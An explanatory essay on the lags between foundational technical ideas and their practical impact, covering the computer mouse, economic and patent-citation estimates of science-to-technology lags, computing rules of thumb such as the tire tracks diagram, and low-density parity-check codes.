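# How long foundational technical ideas take to have practical impact, and what those lags can forecast

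## What a lag measures

Foundational ideas are published concepts, theorems or algorithms on which later working systems depend. In computing and artificial intelligence (AI), they have often taken decades to go from first publication to wide practical use. This delay is usually called a lag, and forecasters use past lags as evidence of how long a new idea might take. Economists, medical researchers and historians of technology have measured lags ranging from about one year to more than fifty. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they timed.

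A lag is the time between a start event and an end event, and it can't be measured until both are specified.

### Start and end events

Most technical ideas that succeed go through five events. Someone publishes the idea, a laboratory demonstrates a working version, a company sells a first product, and many people come to use it. Use may eventually grow large enough for economists to find its effect in output or productivity figures.

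Anyone can usually look up the dates of publication, demonstration and first sale. Dating wide use requires choosing a threshold, because the number of users grows gradually. In an abstract for Princeton University's *The Creative Mind & Leadership Series*, the computer scientist Bill Buxton suggests that a technology is mature when it has become a $1 billion industry. A threshold of half of all households could give a quite different year for the same product.

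Estimates of lags in medicine show why the start and end events need clear definitions. Health researchers often repeat that research takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that estimated such lags and found few that were comparable. Some measured from ethical approval to first publication, some from publication to a clinical guideline, and some from the synthesis of a chemical to its approval as a drug. Three separate estimates were 17 years, but they covered different parts of the process, so their agreement confirms very little. One of the three was the sum of results for separate phases. One phase had a range of 6 to 13 years, and when Morris and colleagues allowed for that range, the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years.

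Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to decide in advance which events to measure between. They cut a list of nearly 200 possible markers down to 11, each with a clear date where possible, such as the filing of a patent or the recruitment of the first patient. They then timed seven case studies from discovery to implementation in the United Kingdom. An early-intervention service for schizophrenia took 18 years, and cognitive behavioural therapy for depression took 49. In their work on smoking, the lag depended heavily on the end event. A ban on television advertising came 26 years after the first evidence linking smoking with ill health, and a widespread advertising ban came 54 years after it.

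Stages also overlap, so adding up their lengths can count the same years twice. In research on screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, a community study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the first large randomised trial had already begun in 1989. Hanney and colleagues therefore counted five years for that stage instead of seven. They also concede that any choice of start point is partly arbitrary and greatly affects the total.

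Energy researchers similarly disagree about whether societies switch fuels slowly or quickly. *The history and politics of energy transitions* concludes that both sides are partly right. It cites one definition of a transition, the time between a new energy source's introduction and its rise to a substantial share of the market, but "substantial" could mean a wide range of shares.

### The computer mouse

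There are several correct answers to how long the computer mouse took, depending on which milestone marks the end. Tim Lee, a journalist quoted in Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long to Move From Concept to Commercial*, dates its invention to 1963, a public demonstration to 1968, a laboratory system to 1973, a personal computer to 1984, and wide adoption to the early 1990s. The lag from invention was 5 years to the demonstration, 21 years to the personal computer, and about 30 years to wide adoption.

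Lee could have chosen a different starting date. Doug Engelbart, who ran a laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute, had the idea for the mouse at a conference in 1961 and wrote it in his notebook. The Computer History Museum's *The Mouse* dates his first design to 1963. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, the engineer Bill English built the first prototype in the autumn of 1964, and the team published its comparison of pointing devices in 1965. The Stanford Research Institute applied for a patent in 1967 and received it in 1970.

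The end date is also uncertain. In *The Long Nose of Innovation*, Buxton (2008) says he believes the PERQ-1 workstation of 1980 was the first commercially available computer with a mouse. He credits the Macintosh of January 1984 with bringing the mouse to public attention and dates its ubiquity to the release of Windows 95. Combining these dates gives sixteen different lags.

| Start event | Public demonstration (1968) | First commercial computer with a mouse (1980) | Macintosh (1984) | Windows 95 (1995) |
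|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook entry (1961) | 7 years | 19 years | 23 years | 34 years |
| First design (1963) | 5 years | 17 years | 21 years | 32 years |
| First prototype (1964) | 4 years | 16 years | 20 years | 31 years |
| Published study (1965) | 3 years | 15 years | 19 years | 30 years |

In this table, the choice of end event changes the lag far more than the choice of start event. Moving the start from the notebook to the published study shortens the lag by 4 years, while moving the end from the demonstration to Windows 95 lengthens it by 27. This will not hold for every idea, because a theorem can be published decades before anyone builds on it, and its lag then depends almost entirely on which start event is chosen.

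It is also somewhat unclear which idea to time. Engineers at the German firm Telefunken invented their own mouse in the mid-1960s and described it in 1968. It used a rolling ball instead of the two wheels in Engelbart's, and according to the Computer History Museum, the ball became the standard for decades. The lag for a hand-held device that moves a cursor starts with Engelbart, but the lag for the design most people eventually used could fairly start with Telefunken.

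The mouse worked before it was fit to sell. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had one on its Alto computer by about 1973, but Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Mouse* describes that version as too expensive, too delicate and too hard to keep clean to be a product. Jim Sachs, one of the designers who had to make a cheap, sturdy mouse, regarded Xerox's as a laboratory instrument. The wait also affected the inventors. The BBC's *Bill English* recounts that the patent expired in 1987, before the mouse became common, and that neither Engelbart nor English grew rich from it.

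### Brooks's four time scales

*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, August 2026) divides the process into broader stages and gives a duration for each. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist famous for the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He is also a harsh critic of the current enthusiasm for humanoid robots, according to Fernholz's *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*. Brooks complains that people make badly wrong predictions because they jump between time scales.

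In his account, new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and longer when there are many false starts or one very hard step. After that, a major new variation on the same idea often appears every six months or so.

Hype has its own time scale, but Brooks doesn't say how long it is. As an example, he saw the phrase "AI agents" on no San Francisco buses in mid-2025 and on almost all of them a year later.

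Deployment at scale is the stage between a solidly engineered product and mass adoption. It takes longer for hardware than for software, but Brooks estimates that even software takes 20 years or more, although an extra copy costs nothing to make, because businesses wait to see how others fare or prefer their existing habits. Bell Labs began work on the Unix operating system in 1969, and commercial versions were shipping 15 years later. Linux, a free version, dates from 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.

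Reshaping the economy is the slowest of the four. By his count, domestic electrification, commercial air travel and container shipping each took more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

These durations are one practitioner's judgement. Brooks has long experience of technologies succeeding and failing, but he argues from examples he chose himself, with no dataset and no rule for which cases count. He is also inconsistent about which events he counts from. He defines deployment as beginning with an engineered product, but his main hardware example begins with a talk he heard in 1987 about a demonstration in which a car drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. He says neural networks were sixty years in the making, which fits a start in 1960, but the figure would be about eighty if he counted from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, which he also cites.

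The distinction between the pace of research and the pace of adoption is more reliable than the estimated lags. New laboratory results every six months are no reason to expect adoption to move as fast, whether software takes 15 years to spread or 25.

### Gestation lag and application lag

Economists who study company research use much narrower terms. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, define the gestation lag as the time from the start of a research project to its completion, and the application lag as the time from completion to commercial use. Together they make up the total lag, the average time between spending a research dollar and the first revenue it produces.

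Pakes and Schankerman calculated these lags from two older datasets on firms. In electronics, the gestation lag was 0.82 years and the application lag was 0.35, for a total of 1.17 years. In durable goods, the lags were 1.15 and 1.47 years, for a total of 2.62. They judged a range of 1.2 to 2.5 years good enough for estimating how profitable research is for the firm that pays for it.

The lag is two years for a company project and thirty for the mouse partly because the two figures cover different periods. A firm opens a project when an idea already looks feasible, often long after its publication, and the project's lag ends with the first revenue, when wide use may still be far off. Measured this way, the lag for the commercial mouse would start roughly when Sachs and his colleagues took up the redesign, two decades into its history. Pakes and Schankerman also measure the average lag per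 dollar spent, which is shorter than the project because firms spend most heavily late in it.

Studies that use the term "gestation lag" do not always measure between the same events. In *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science*, Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2019) studied firms that supply CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They use the term for the time from a firm's first CERN order to a patent application, which they treat as a proxy for the end of the project. They find that the effect on patenting takes five to eight years to appear. That is several times the 1984 figure, which was for a different kind of work and measured between different events.

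### Cases missing from the record

Careful dating does not solve the problem of choosing which ideas to date. People who collect lags mostly start from technologies they have heard of, and they have heard of them because the technologies worked. This selection on success leaves out ideas that never had impact. Brooks mentions the Hyperloop, a much-publicised transport scheme. Every company formed to commercialise it has now shut down, so a list of the lags of successful transport technologies would omit it. More careful work can have the same fault. Pakes and Schankerman point out that one of their two sources covered only projects that had resulted in significant innovations.

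Right truncation occurs when a dataset leaves out ideas that have not yet succeeded but still may, and it makes recent lags look short. Suppose someone in 2026 lists ideas that have reached wide use, with the year each was published. An idea from 1966 can appear on the list with a lag of up to 60 years. An idea from 2016 can appear only if it took ten years or less, because slower ideas from that year have not yet reached wide use. The recent entries will therefore all have short lags, even if adoption has not sped up.

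A reader commenting on Brooks's essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years now instead of the earlier twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake. He may be right, but he gave no data. The cycles could seem shorter because they really are or because of truncation, and we cannot determine which from a list of finished successes.

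A dataset can instead keep ideas whose lags have not ended, recording each lag as "longer than the idea's present age". These are called censored cases, and self-driving cars are one. Brooks reports that Waymo, which he regards as the clear leader in the United States, now has a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the cars in the city. Counted from the Munich demonstration he heard about in 1987, the lag would be recorded in 2026 as "longer than 39 years". That is less information than a finished lag would provide, but leaving the row out would lose it.

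### From past lags to a forecast

Self-driving cars also show how people turn past lags into predictions. Around 2013 Lee applied a rule to them that he attributed to Buxton: computing technologies typically take thirty years to go from first laboratory prototype to commercial ubiquity. He counted from 2005, the year he gave for the first car capable of driving itself long distances. In the passage that Mother Jones reproduces, he predicted that commercial self-driving cars would arrive sometime in the 2020s and be widely adopted in the 2030s.

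The first half of that forecast looks good in 2026, and the second half is still open. But the same rule, counted from the 1987 demonstration, would have predicted wide adoption by 2017, which did not happen. The rule includes no criterion for choosing the start event, and a forecaster who chooses it after seeing how things are going can make almost any rule of thumb look accurate.

Average lags can also change. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines what had changed so that a vaccine might take 17 months, rather than the 17 years usually cited for medical research. If the reasons for a lag can change, a forecast based on past lags depends on those reasons still applying to the new case.

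A forecaster who knows how long past ideas took to get from a stated start to a stated end wants to apply that to a new idea that has just passed the same start. The aim is to estimate the chance that the idea will be in wide use after ten years, after twenty, or ever. Estimating that chance requires counting all the ideas that once stood at the same point, including those that never came into wide use. Buxton writes that any technology that will have significant impact over the next ten years is already at least ten years old. If he is right, an investor should look among ideas at least that old, but his claim doesn't give the odds for any one of them, since most ideas of that age might never matter.

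## Measured lags from science to technology

The mouse has sixteen lags because anyone timing a single invention can choose among several dates. Economists and bibliometricians, who study publication records statistically, limit that choice by applying one rule to a whole industry or field. They match productivity figures to earlier research, trace citations in patents back to scientific papers, or survey firms. The typical lags they find range from about three to about thirty years.

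### Productivity and earlier research

A production-function study relates an industry's output to its inputs, which can include knowledge as well as labour and capital. Because research takes time to have an effect, economists count past research as well as the current year's. Healthcare Economist's *How does one measure the value of R&D* (2013) describes a common way of doing this, in which the stock of knowledge is a weighted sum of research spending:

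K(t) = b(0)·R(t) + b(1)·R(t − 1) + … + b(L)·R(t − L)

Economists can estimate how long research takes to affect productivity by trying different delays and seeing which best predicts productivity. They assign a weight to research spending from each past year, up to a maximum delay. If the weight is largest for spending from twenty years ago, research contributes most to productivity twenty years later.

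Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, used measures of accumulated academic science to explain productivity in manufacturing industries. He found that academic research affected productivity in the industries that absorbed it roughly 20 years after it appeared. The lag was roughly 10 years for academic technology (applied fields such as engineering) and roughly 30 years for academic science that reached an industry through other industries.

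Adams measures the lag until the productivity of an entire industry changes, which is much closer to practical use than a patent is. The lags therefore include the time firms took to turn research into products or processes, and the time before enough firms used them to affect the industry's productivity figures.

Lags are hard to tell apart with this method when research grows steadily. If spending rises by 5 per cent every year, spending lagged twenty years has the same shape as spending lagged ten years, at a lower level. A regression on growth rates or logarithms then can't distinguish a ten-year lag from a twenty-year one. The estimate has to come from years when research grew unusually fast or slowly, or from differences between industries, so it can depend heavily on the economist's assumptions about the lag. Bastianin and colleagues cite a 1979 survey by the economist Zvi Griliches,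 who found that differing assumptions about lags made studies of the return to research difficult to compare.

Adams's evidence is also old. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) warns that it describes science and industry several decades ago and relies on outdated statistical methods, though he knows of no direct update. His warning concerns Adams's estimates of the share of productivity growth that came from science, which range from 57 to 136 per cent for 1953 to 1966. A share above 100 per cent is possible if something else was holding productivity back, but it suggests that the model may overstate science's contribution. The lags come from the same data, so similar caution applies to them.

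Even a perfect estimate of this kind would be an average over all the research that contributed to an industry, so it can't show what proportion of individual ideas took five years, took forty, or never had any effect.

### Citations from patents to papers

Patents list earlier work related to the invention, including scientific papers. Researchers can match these references to a publication database and count the years between paper and patent in millions of cases.

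In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations linking nearly 5 million United States patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013. They also counted indirect links, as Madhusoodanan (2017) explains in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*. A paper that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1. If that paper cites an older one, the older paper has a distance of 2, and so on.

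Patent applications came an average of about six years after the papers they cited directly. Indirect links typically occurred within 20 years. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80 per cent were linked directly or indirectly to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents were linked back to a paper in the same way. Patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science were among the most likely to cite papers. Mathematics papers were the least likely to be cited directly by a patent, although many had indirect links.

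Jones concluded that discoveries yield practical benefits in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". This partly reflects the range of the data, since the earliest paper dates from 1945 and the latest patent from 2015, so no measured lag could exceed 70 years. Counting a citation in a patent as a practical benefit is also generous. The Stanford Research Institute applied for its patent on the mouse in 1967, seventeen years before the Macintosh brought the device to public attention, and many patents never lead to a product.

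A citation does not prove that the inventor used the paper. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2020) reviews several attempts to check this. Callaert and colleagues interviewed inventors in Belgium and found that about half of the scientific references were unimportant or merely background, and that 30 per cent of the patents inspired by scientific knowledge cited no papers. But Roach and Cohen compared citations with a survey of laboratory managers and found that citations to papers matched the managers' accounts of how they used public research better than citations to other patents did. Citation lags are probably much more useful for comparing large groups of papers than for dating the influence of any single one.

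The measured lag also depends on whether a study starts from patents or from papers. Ke describes a 1992 study by Narin and Olivastro that started from patents and looked back at the papers they cited, finding a median lag of 3 to 4 years in electronics and pharmaceuticals. Looking back favours short lags when the scientific literature is growing, because there are more recent papers to cite than old ones. Starting from papers and looking forward to the patents that cite them avoids that problem, but misses citations made after the data end. Ke's earlier *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) took this approach and found that citations from patents generally came later than citations from other papers, with a median difference of six years.

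Firms may learn about research well before they patent anything based on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured citations between scientific papers in the United States and found that the most common (modal) lag between firms and universities averaged three years. The mean lag could be much longer if a few citations come very late. If firms typically cite academic work after three years and productivity responds after twenty, slow communication probably explains little of the delay.

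### What firms report

Researchers can avoid the problem of interpreting citations by asking companies directly which innovations depended on academic work. For *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries. The firms judged that, without recent academic research, about a tenth of the products and processes they introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been substantially delayed or never developed. On average, about seven years passed between the end of the research and the first commercial introduction, and this lag tended to be longer for large firms than for small ones.

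Seven years is about a third of Adams's main figure, even though a product launch would seem to come later than a patent. The main reason is that Mansfield counted research as "recent" only if it came from the 15 years before the innovation reached the market. A product that depended on a thirty-year-old theorem would not count as depending on recent research, so it could not lengthen the average. This definition suits a study of whether firms still need universities, but it excludes the long lags that matter most for foundational ideas.

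Mansfield also measured the lag only up to the first sale, whereas Adams measured it up to an effect on a whole industry. Imperfect recall may shorten Mansfield's figures further, because managers are more likely to remember the paper that solved a recent problem than the older work behind it.

Lags measured in company projects are shorter still. Pakes and Schankerman proposed 1.2 to 2.5 years, counted from when a firm starts spending, but most such projects may owe little to recent science. Clancy cites a 1994 survey in which research managers at major corporations estimated that about 20 per cent of their projects depended on public research. Work at the scientific frontier takes longer. Bastianin and colleagues estimate five to eight years for CERN's suppliers, and they quote an earlier estimate of "several years up to a decade" before a new technological application earns revenue, depending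 on how novel it is.

### Why Clancy settles on twenty years

Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, modeled what the world would lose if science stopped for a year. He assumes that basic discoveries take 20 years to affect technology in advanced economies such as the United States, and that the benefits take another 54 years to reach the average person worldwide.

He bases the first figure on two kinds of evidence. Statistical studies relate changes in research funding to later changes in productivity, and patent studies measure the age of the science that inventors cite. He thinks both support a rule of thumb of about twenty years.

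The six-year average for direct citations is consistent with this because it covers only the last step, from a paper to a patent. A basic discovery often reaches that step through a series of later papers, and Ahmadpoor and Jones found that such indirect links typically took up to twenty years. Inventors then still had to turn their patents into something useful. Adams's 20-year figure runs from academic research to productivity, so it covers some of the same steps and some later ones.

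The estimates therefore agree less closely than they appear to, as with the 17-year estimates in medicine. Twenty years is also only the middle of Adams's three results. His 10-year lag may be a better starting point for an applied engineering result, while a theorem in pure mathematics could easily take more than twenty years.

In Clancy's model, the whole effect of the pause also arrives at a single date. He acknowledges that the effects would be spread over many years, but assumes that this makes little difference to his totals. That is reasonable when adding up the benefits of all science, but someone forecasting the impact of a single idea needs to know how wide the spread is.

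### The spread around the average

Two studies report the spread of lags from a scientific paper's publication to its first citation in a patent. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) examined papers that other scientists neglected for years and then cited heavily. To qualify, a paper from 1980 to 1994 had to average no more than one citation a year for its first ten years and at least five a year for the next ten. Ke searched United States patents up to 2012 for citations to 3.7 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 1999, whether neglected or not.

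| Papers | Share cited in a patent | Mean lag | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected physics | 16% | 13.7 years | 6.2 years | 1–29 years |
| Neglected chemistry | 23% | 12.4 years | 5.6 years | 1–29 years |
| Neglected engineering and computer science | 29% | 11.8 years | 5.6 years | 1–27 years |
| Biomedical | 11% | 9.6 years | 5.5 years | 0–32 years |

If the physics lags followed a bell curve, about two-thirds would fall within one standard deviation of the mean, or between 7.5 and 20 years. But lags could be measured only for the 16 per cent of papers that a patent had cited by the end of the data. Most of the neglected physics papers had no patent citation, so a forecast of about 14 years for every one of them would be wrong in most cases.

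Two of van Raan's examples, both published in 1992, had very different lags. Tassiulas and Ephremides's paper on scheduling in radio networks drew little notice from scientists until 2003 and was first cited in a patent in 2008. A patent cited Birks and Li's paper on the shape of tapered optical fibres after four years, seven years before other scientists took much interest. Across his sample, van Raan found that neither the depth of a paper's neglect nor the number of citations it later received was related to how soon a patent cited it.

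He was surprised that patents cited these papers so often, since only about 4 per cent of all papers receive a patent citation. The way he chose his sample could explain much of the difference, because it included only papers that scientists eventually cited heavily, and Ke found that such papers are also more likely to be cited in patents.

Ke also tested whether the lag depends on the kind of research, using the subject terms that librarians assign to each biomedical paper. He classed papers with only human-related terms as clinical, those with only cell or animal terms as highly basic, and those with both as mixed. He measured a paper's novelty by counting its pairs of terms that no earlier paper had combined, and classed the top 5 per cent in each field and year as highly novel.

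| Type of biomedical paper | Share cited in a patent | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 4.5% | 10.5 years |
| Mixed | 18.8% | 8.9 years |
| Highly basic | 13.8% | 9.7 years |
| No new combinations | 7.9% | 10.1 years |
| Moderately novel | 13.5% | 9.3 years |
| Highly novel | 14.0% | 9.4 years |

Basic and novel work was cited in patents slightly sooner. After adjusting for field, publication year and other differences, Ke found that mixed papers received their first patent citation about nine months sooner than clinical ones. Highly novel papers received theirs about six months sooner than papers with no new combinations. He suggests that novel papers face less competition for attention because they cover less popular topics. He shows that their topics are less popular, but not that this is why they are cited sooner.

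These differences are tiny compared with the standard deviation of more than five years. The type of paper mattered much more for whether a patent cited it at all, with mixed papers about four times as likely to be cited as clinical ones. The averages also exclude any paper that no patent had yet cited in 2012, so they could miss a few very novel ideas with very long lags.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

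Van Raan reports that the average lag for the neglected papers he studied fell by about five years over a fifteen-year period. In chemistry it fell from 14.7 years for papers published in 1980–82 to 10.1 for those from 1992–94. In engineering and computer science it rose from 12.4 to 14.7 before falling to 9.1. He suggests that people are discovering technologically important papers sooner.

Van Raan's patent data end in about 2012, however, so a paper from 1980 had more than thirty years to receive its first patent citation, while a paper from 1994 had fewer than twenty. This cutoff alone could make the average lag fall, and he did not allow for it in his calculations. His only caution about the trend is that the standard deviations are large.

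Truncation could also explain his other figures. In chemistry, patents had cited 38 per cent of the neglected papers from 1980–82 but only 24 per cent of those from 1992–94. In engineering and computer science, the share fell from 36 to 20 per cent. Van Raan thinks this may be because people now notice useful papers before they can become neglected, but patents may not yet have cited many of the later papers. He adds that his work on more recent papers seems to confirm the trend, but those papers had even less time to be cited. The lag may have shortened, but to show this he would have to count citations over the same number of years after publication for every group of papers.

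In clean energy, by contrast, Perrons and Jaffe's *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* found that the average lag between scientific findings and the patents that used them rose from about five years to about eight after the 1980s. This result is less vulnerable to right truncation because it counts back from issued patents, whose reference lists are already complete. But the average age of those references also depends on how fast the literature is growing. If growth slows, patents will cite older papers on average, even if inventors take up new findings as quickly as before.

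## How long ideas in computing took

Averages across whole industries give little idea of how long any one technology took. People who study computing have more often dated technologies individually. Their rules of thumb are 10 to 15 years, about 17 years, and about 30 years, and the shortest and longest come from the same diagram.

### The tire tracks diagram

A board of the US National Research Council published the diagram in 1995 to show how research had led to large computing industries. People call it the "tire tracks" chart because of how it looks. Each sector of the industry has a set of parallel lines along a timeline, which the Computing Research Association's *Talking Points for the CSTB Tire Tracks Chart* explains. A red line marks the years of university research, and a blue line marks the years of research in industrial laboratories. A dotted black line begins with the first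 product and turns solid green when the sector becomes a billion-dollar market. Arrows show people and ideas moving between the lines.

The 1995 version had nine sectors, which the computer scientist Mark Hill lists as timesharing, graphics, networking, workstations, windows, RISC (a simpler style of processor), VLSI chip design, RAID disk storage and parallel computing. A 2003 revision added ten more.

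For the 2012 edition, the board regrouped the diagram into eight broad research areas, such as databases and computer graphics, and paired each with a present-day industry. It also named companies that had benefited from the research and added a thicker green line for markets that had grown well beyond $1 billion. In the accompanying text, the National Academies' *Universities, Industry, and Government*, the board concedes that each research area contributed to several industries. Lags are harder to read from this version because each line now begins with a whole field instead of a single idea.

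The start dates can also change. According to Hill, the board lengthened the lag for microprocessors in the 2016 edition by moving the start of the underlying research back to 1965, six years before anyone invented a microprocessor.

*From Science Fiction to Science Fact* (Gill, 2025) reports that the 2020 edition has more than 800 data points. Beth Mynatt, who chaired the edition's committee, emphasises "resurgence", when a seemingly dormant field such as AI becomes economically important, and "confluence", when computing combines with another industry such as agriculture.

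### Four technologies with dates

The 2020 diagram in the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* comes with a table of dates for individual technologies. Four of these technologies show how much the lags vary.

| Technology | Early research | Commercial milestone | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local area networks | University of Hawaii's wireless packet network, 1971 | 3Com's first product, 1981 | 10 years |
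| RISC processors | IBM's 801 project, from 1975 | MIPS R2000 chip, 1985 | 10 years |
| Cloud computing | Clusters of linked computers, early 1990s | Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud, 2006 | 15 years |
| Virtualization | IBM, late 1960s | Founding of VMware, 1998 | 30 years |

Virtualization lets one computer behave like several. IBM developed it so that many people could share an expensive machine, and Stanford researchers revived it in the late 1990s so that one machine could run several operating systems. The thirty-year lag includes a first period of use and a lull before that revival. The lag is only a year or two if measured from the revival.

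The lag for personal computers depends greatly on which event marks its end, even within the diagram. Hill reads the sector as passing $1 billion in annual revenue in the mid-1980s and $10 billion in the early 2000s. The lag from the Xerox Alto of 1973 is about 12 years to the first threshold and about 30 to the second.

In the National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003), the longest lags were for technologies that needed a great deal of computing. The report dates serious work on speech recognition to the early 1970s and the first successful product for continuous speech on personal computers to 1997. Algorithms for shading three-dimensional images date from the 1960s and entered consumer products in the 1990s.

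### Ten to fifteen years, or decades?

The board's best-known rule, drawn from the 1995 diagram, is that at least 10 years, and more often 15, pass between initial research on a major new idea and commercial success. In 2003 the board wrote that research had led "10 to 15 years later" to new product categories that became billion-dollar industries. That interval ends when the products were introduced, though people can easily misread it as the time to billion-dollar revenue, which came later.

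Even that may be too short, since the Computing Research Association says that in a number of cases the earliest research came more than 15 years before the first product. The 2003 report also says that in every case on the diagram the time from first concept to successful market is "measured in decades", which is hard to reconcile with its own rule. A first concept can precede serious research by many years, which may account for some of the difference, but the board doesn't define either event closely enough to tell.

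The board made the diagram to argue that government should pay for long-term research because companies concentrate on their next product or two. Advocates used it in presentations to Congress, and the Computing Research Association's notes are a script for making the same argument. Long lags strengthen that argument, so the board had no particular reason to look for ideas that went from university to market in three years.

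The board chose its examples, which it calls "illustrative rather than exhaustive", and all of them are sectors that succeeded. The diagram is good evidence that large industries have often depended on research done more than a decade earlier, but it gives no estimate of how many research projects of the same age had no practical impact.

### Redwine and Riddle's software study

In 1985, the computer scientists Samuel Redwine and William Riddle tried to measure how long software technologies take to mature. The US Department of Defense was worried that new techniques were reaching its projects too slowly. They collected case studies of technologies, most of them begun in the 1960s and 1970s, including compilers, structured programming, the Unix operating system and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program is correct).

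They divided each history into six phases. Researchers first investigate the basic ideas, and then a community forms around a statement of the problem and partial solutions. In the third phase, people try the technology out and extend it. In the fourth, the developers use it on real problems, and in the fifth, people outside the group do too. The last phase is popularization, with milestones when the technology reaches 40 and 70 per cent of its community.

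*Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) summarizes earlier research, which found that a technology typically took 15 to 20 years to reach the point where it could be popularized. The fastest took 11 years, the slowest took 23, and the mean was 17. Going from a developed technology to wide availability took 7.5 years on average, so more than half of the 17 years passed before the technology was developed.

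Later accounts disagree about what the 17 years cover. Pfleeger starts the slowest case at concept formulation, the second phase, while Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, starts it at basic research. The starting point matters to anyone using the figure, because basic research can go on for years before a field agrees on what its problem is. Locklear also gives the number of case studies as 17 in one place and 14 in another.

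Pfleeger complains that Redwine and Riddle defined "technology" loosely. They included an Air Force regulation on buying software alongside Unix and the whole of software engineering. A regulation can become common practice because an organisation requires it, whereas people usually have to be persuaded to use a programming technique, so an average of their adoption times is hard to apply to either.

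Unlike the board, Redwine and Riddle included technologies that had not yet reached popularization. According to Locklear, six of the 14 had reached it by 1985, among them compilers in 1975, structured programming in 1976 and Unix in 1982. Five more were in use outside the group that developed them, and three were at earlier stages. Any mean for the complete process is therefore based on at most six lags, unless Redwine and Riddle estimated the rest.

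Formal verification was one of the unfinished cases. In 2020 the National Academies wrote that engineers were "increasingly" using formal methods. If that falls short of popularization, the lag for formal verification had passed 40 years by then, compared with 23 years for the slowest case in the 1985 results.

Researchers have cited the study widely. Locklear examined 76 papers that refer to it and classed 63 as agreeing with it. But most were using its conclusions, so they add little independent evidence for the 17-year figure. Redwine and Riddle were more cautious than many of their readers, and thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others.

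### The thirty-year rule

Lee credited his thirty-year rule to Buxton, but Buxton wrote that 20 years was typical and that 30 was "not at all unusual". He gave the mouse and RISC processors as examples of the longer wait.

Buxton took his figures from a report that his Microsoft colleague Butler Lampson presented to the National Research Council's board in 2003. In a post about Buxton's article, the Computing Research Association identified the chart in that report as the tire tracks diagram. The thirty-year rule and the 10-to-15-year rule therefore draw on largely the same cases, so neither can be used to check the other.

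In an example of his own, quoted in Mother Jones, Lee said that the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET, began in 1969 and that Americans had widely adopted home internet access by about 2000, roughly 30 years later. The National Academies, however, trace packet switching to work at the RAND Corporation in 1961 and date the first commercial backbone to 1990. The lag is therefore nearly 40 years from the idea to wide use, but 21 years from the working network to commercial service.

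The rules look more compatible when set out with their start and end events.

| Source | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | Initial research on a major new idea | Commercial success, or a new product category | 10–15 |
| Redwine and Riddle | Basic research or concept formulation | Ready to be popularized | 11–23, mean 17 |
| Buxton | Inception | Billion-dollar industry | 20 typical, 30 not unusual |
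| Lee | First laboratory prototype | Commercial ubiquity | about 30 |

Lee's rule measures from the latest starting point and still gives the longest lag, so the lags must differ mainly because they end at different events. A product can be on sale for 15 years before most people own one. RISC fits this explanation. The first commercial RISC chips arrived about ten years after IBM began its project, but Buxton counts RISC among the thirty-year cases, and the National Academies note that its influence eventually extended to the ARM processors in smartphones.

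The rules also describe different things, which would take the same time only by coincidence. Redwine and Riddle mostly timed methods that programmers had to learn, while the diagram's sectors are industries consisting largely of products that people could buy. In *S&T policy and the Long Nose*, Buxton (2010) applied the 20-year figure to a single company growing from nothing to $1 billion in revenue.

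### Low-density parity-check codes

The rules mostly concern systems that someone could build and improve, and they fit theoretical ideas less well. In 2012 the National Academies described research on the theoretical foundations of computing as "not depicted but equally important". One of their examples is coding theory, the study of how to send messages reliably over a noisy channel, which they credit with methods that come very close to the maximum possible efficiency and support nearly all of today's wireless technologies.

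Low-density parity-check codes are among those methods. Robert Gallager devised them for his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1960 and published them in *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (1962). The sender adds extra bits to a message so that certain small groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. If x is the transmitted string of bits and H is a table of ones and zeros showing which bits belong to which group, every valid string satisfies

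Hx = 0 (mod 2)

"Low density" means that H is almost all zeros, so each check involves only a few bits, which makes decoding manageable. The receiver starts with an estimate of how likely each bit is to be a one. For each check, it then revises the estimate for each bit using the estimates for the other bits in that check. It repeats this until all the checks are satisfied or decoding fails.

Few researchers pursued low-density parity-check codes in the three decades after Robert Gallager's 1962 paper on them, when decoding them demanded more computation than most equipment could offer. In the mid-1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered the codes and showed that they performed close to the theoretical limit. The designers of DVB-S2, a satellite television standard, chose one in 2003. Wi-Fi added an optional version in 2009, and in 2016 the body that writes mobile phone standards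 chose the codes for 5G's data channels. These decisions came 41, 47 and 54 years after Gallager's paper.

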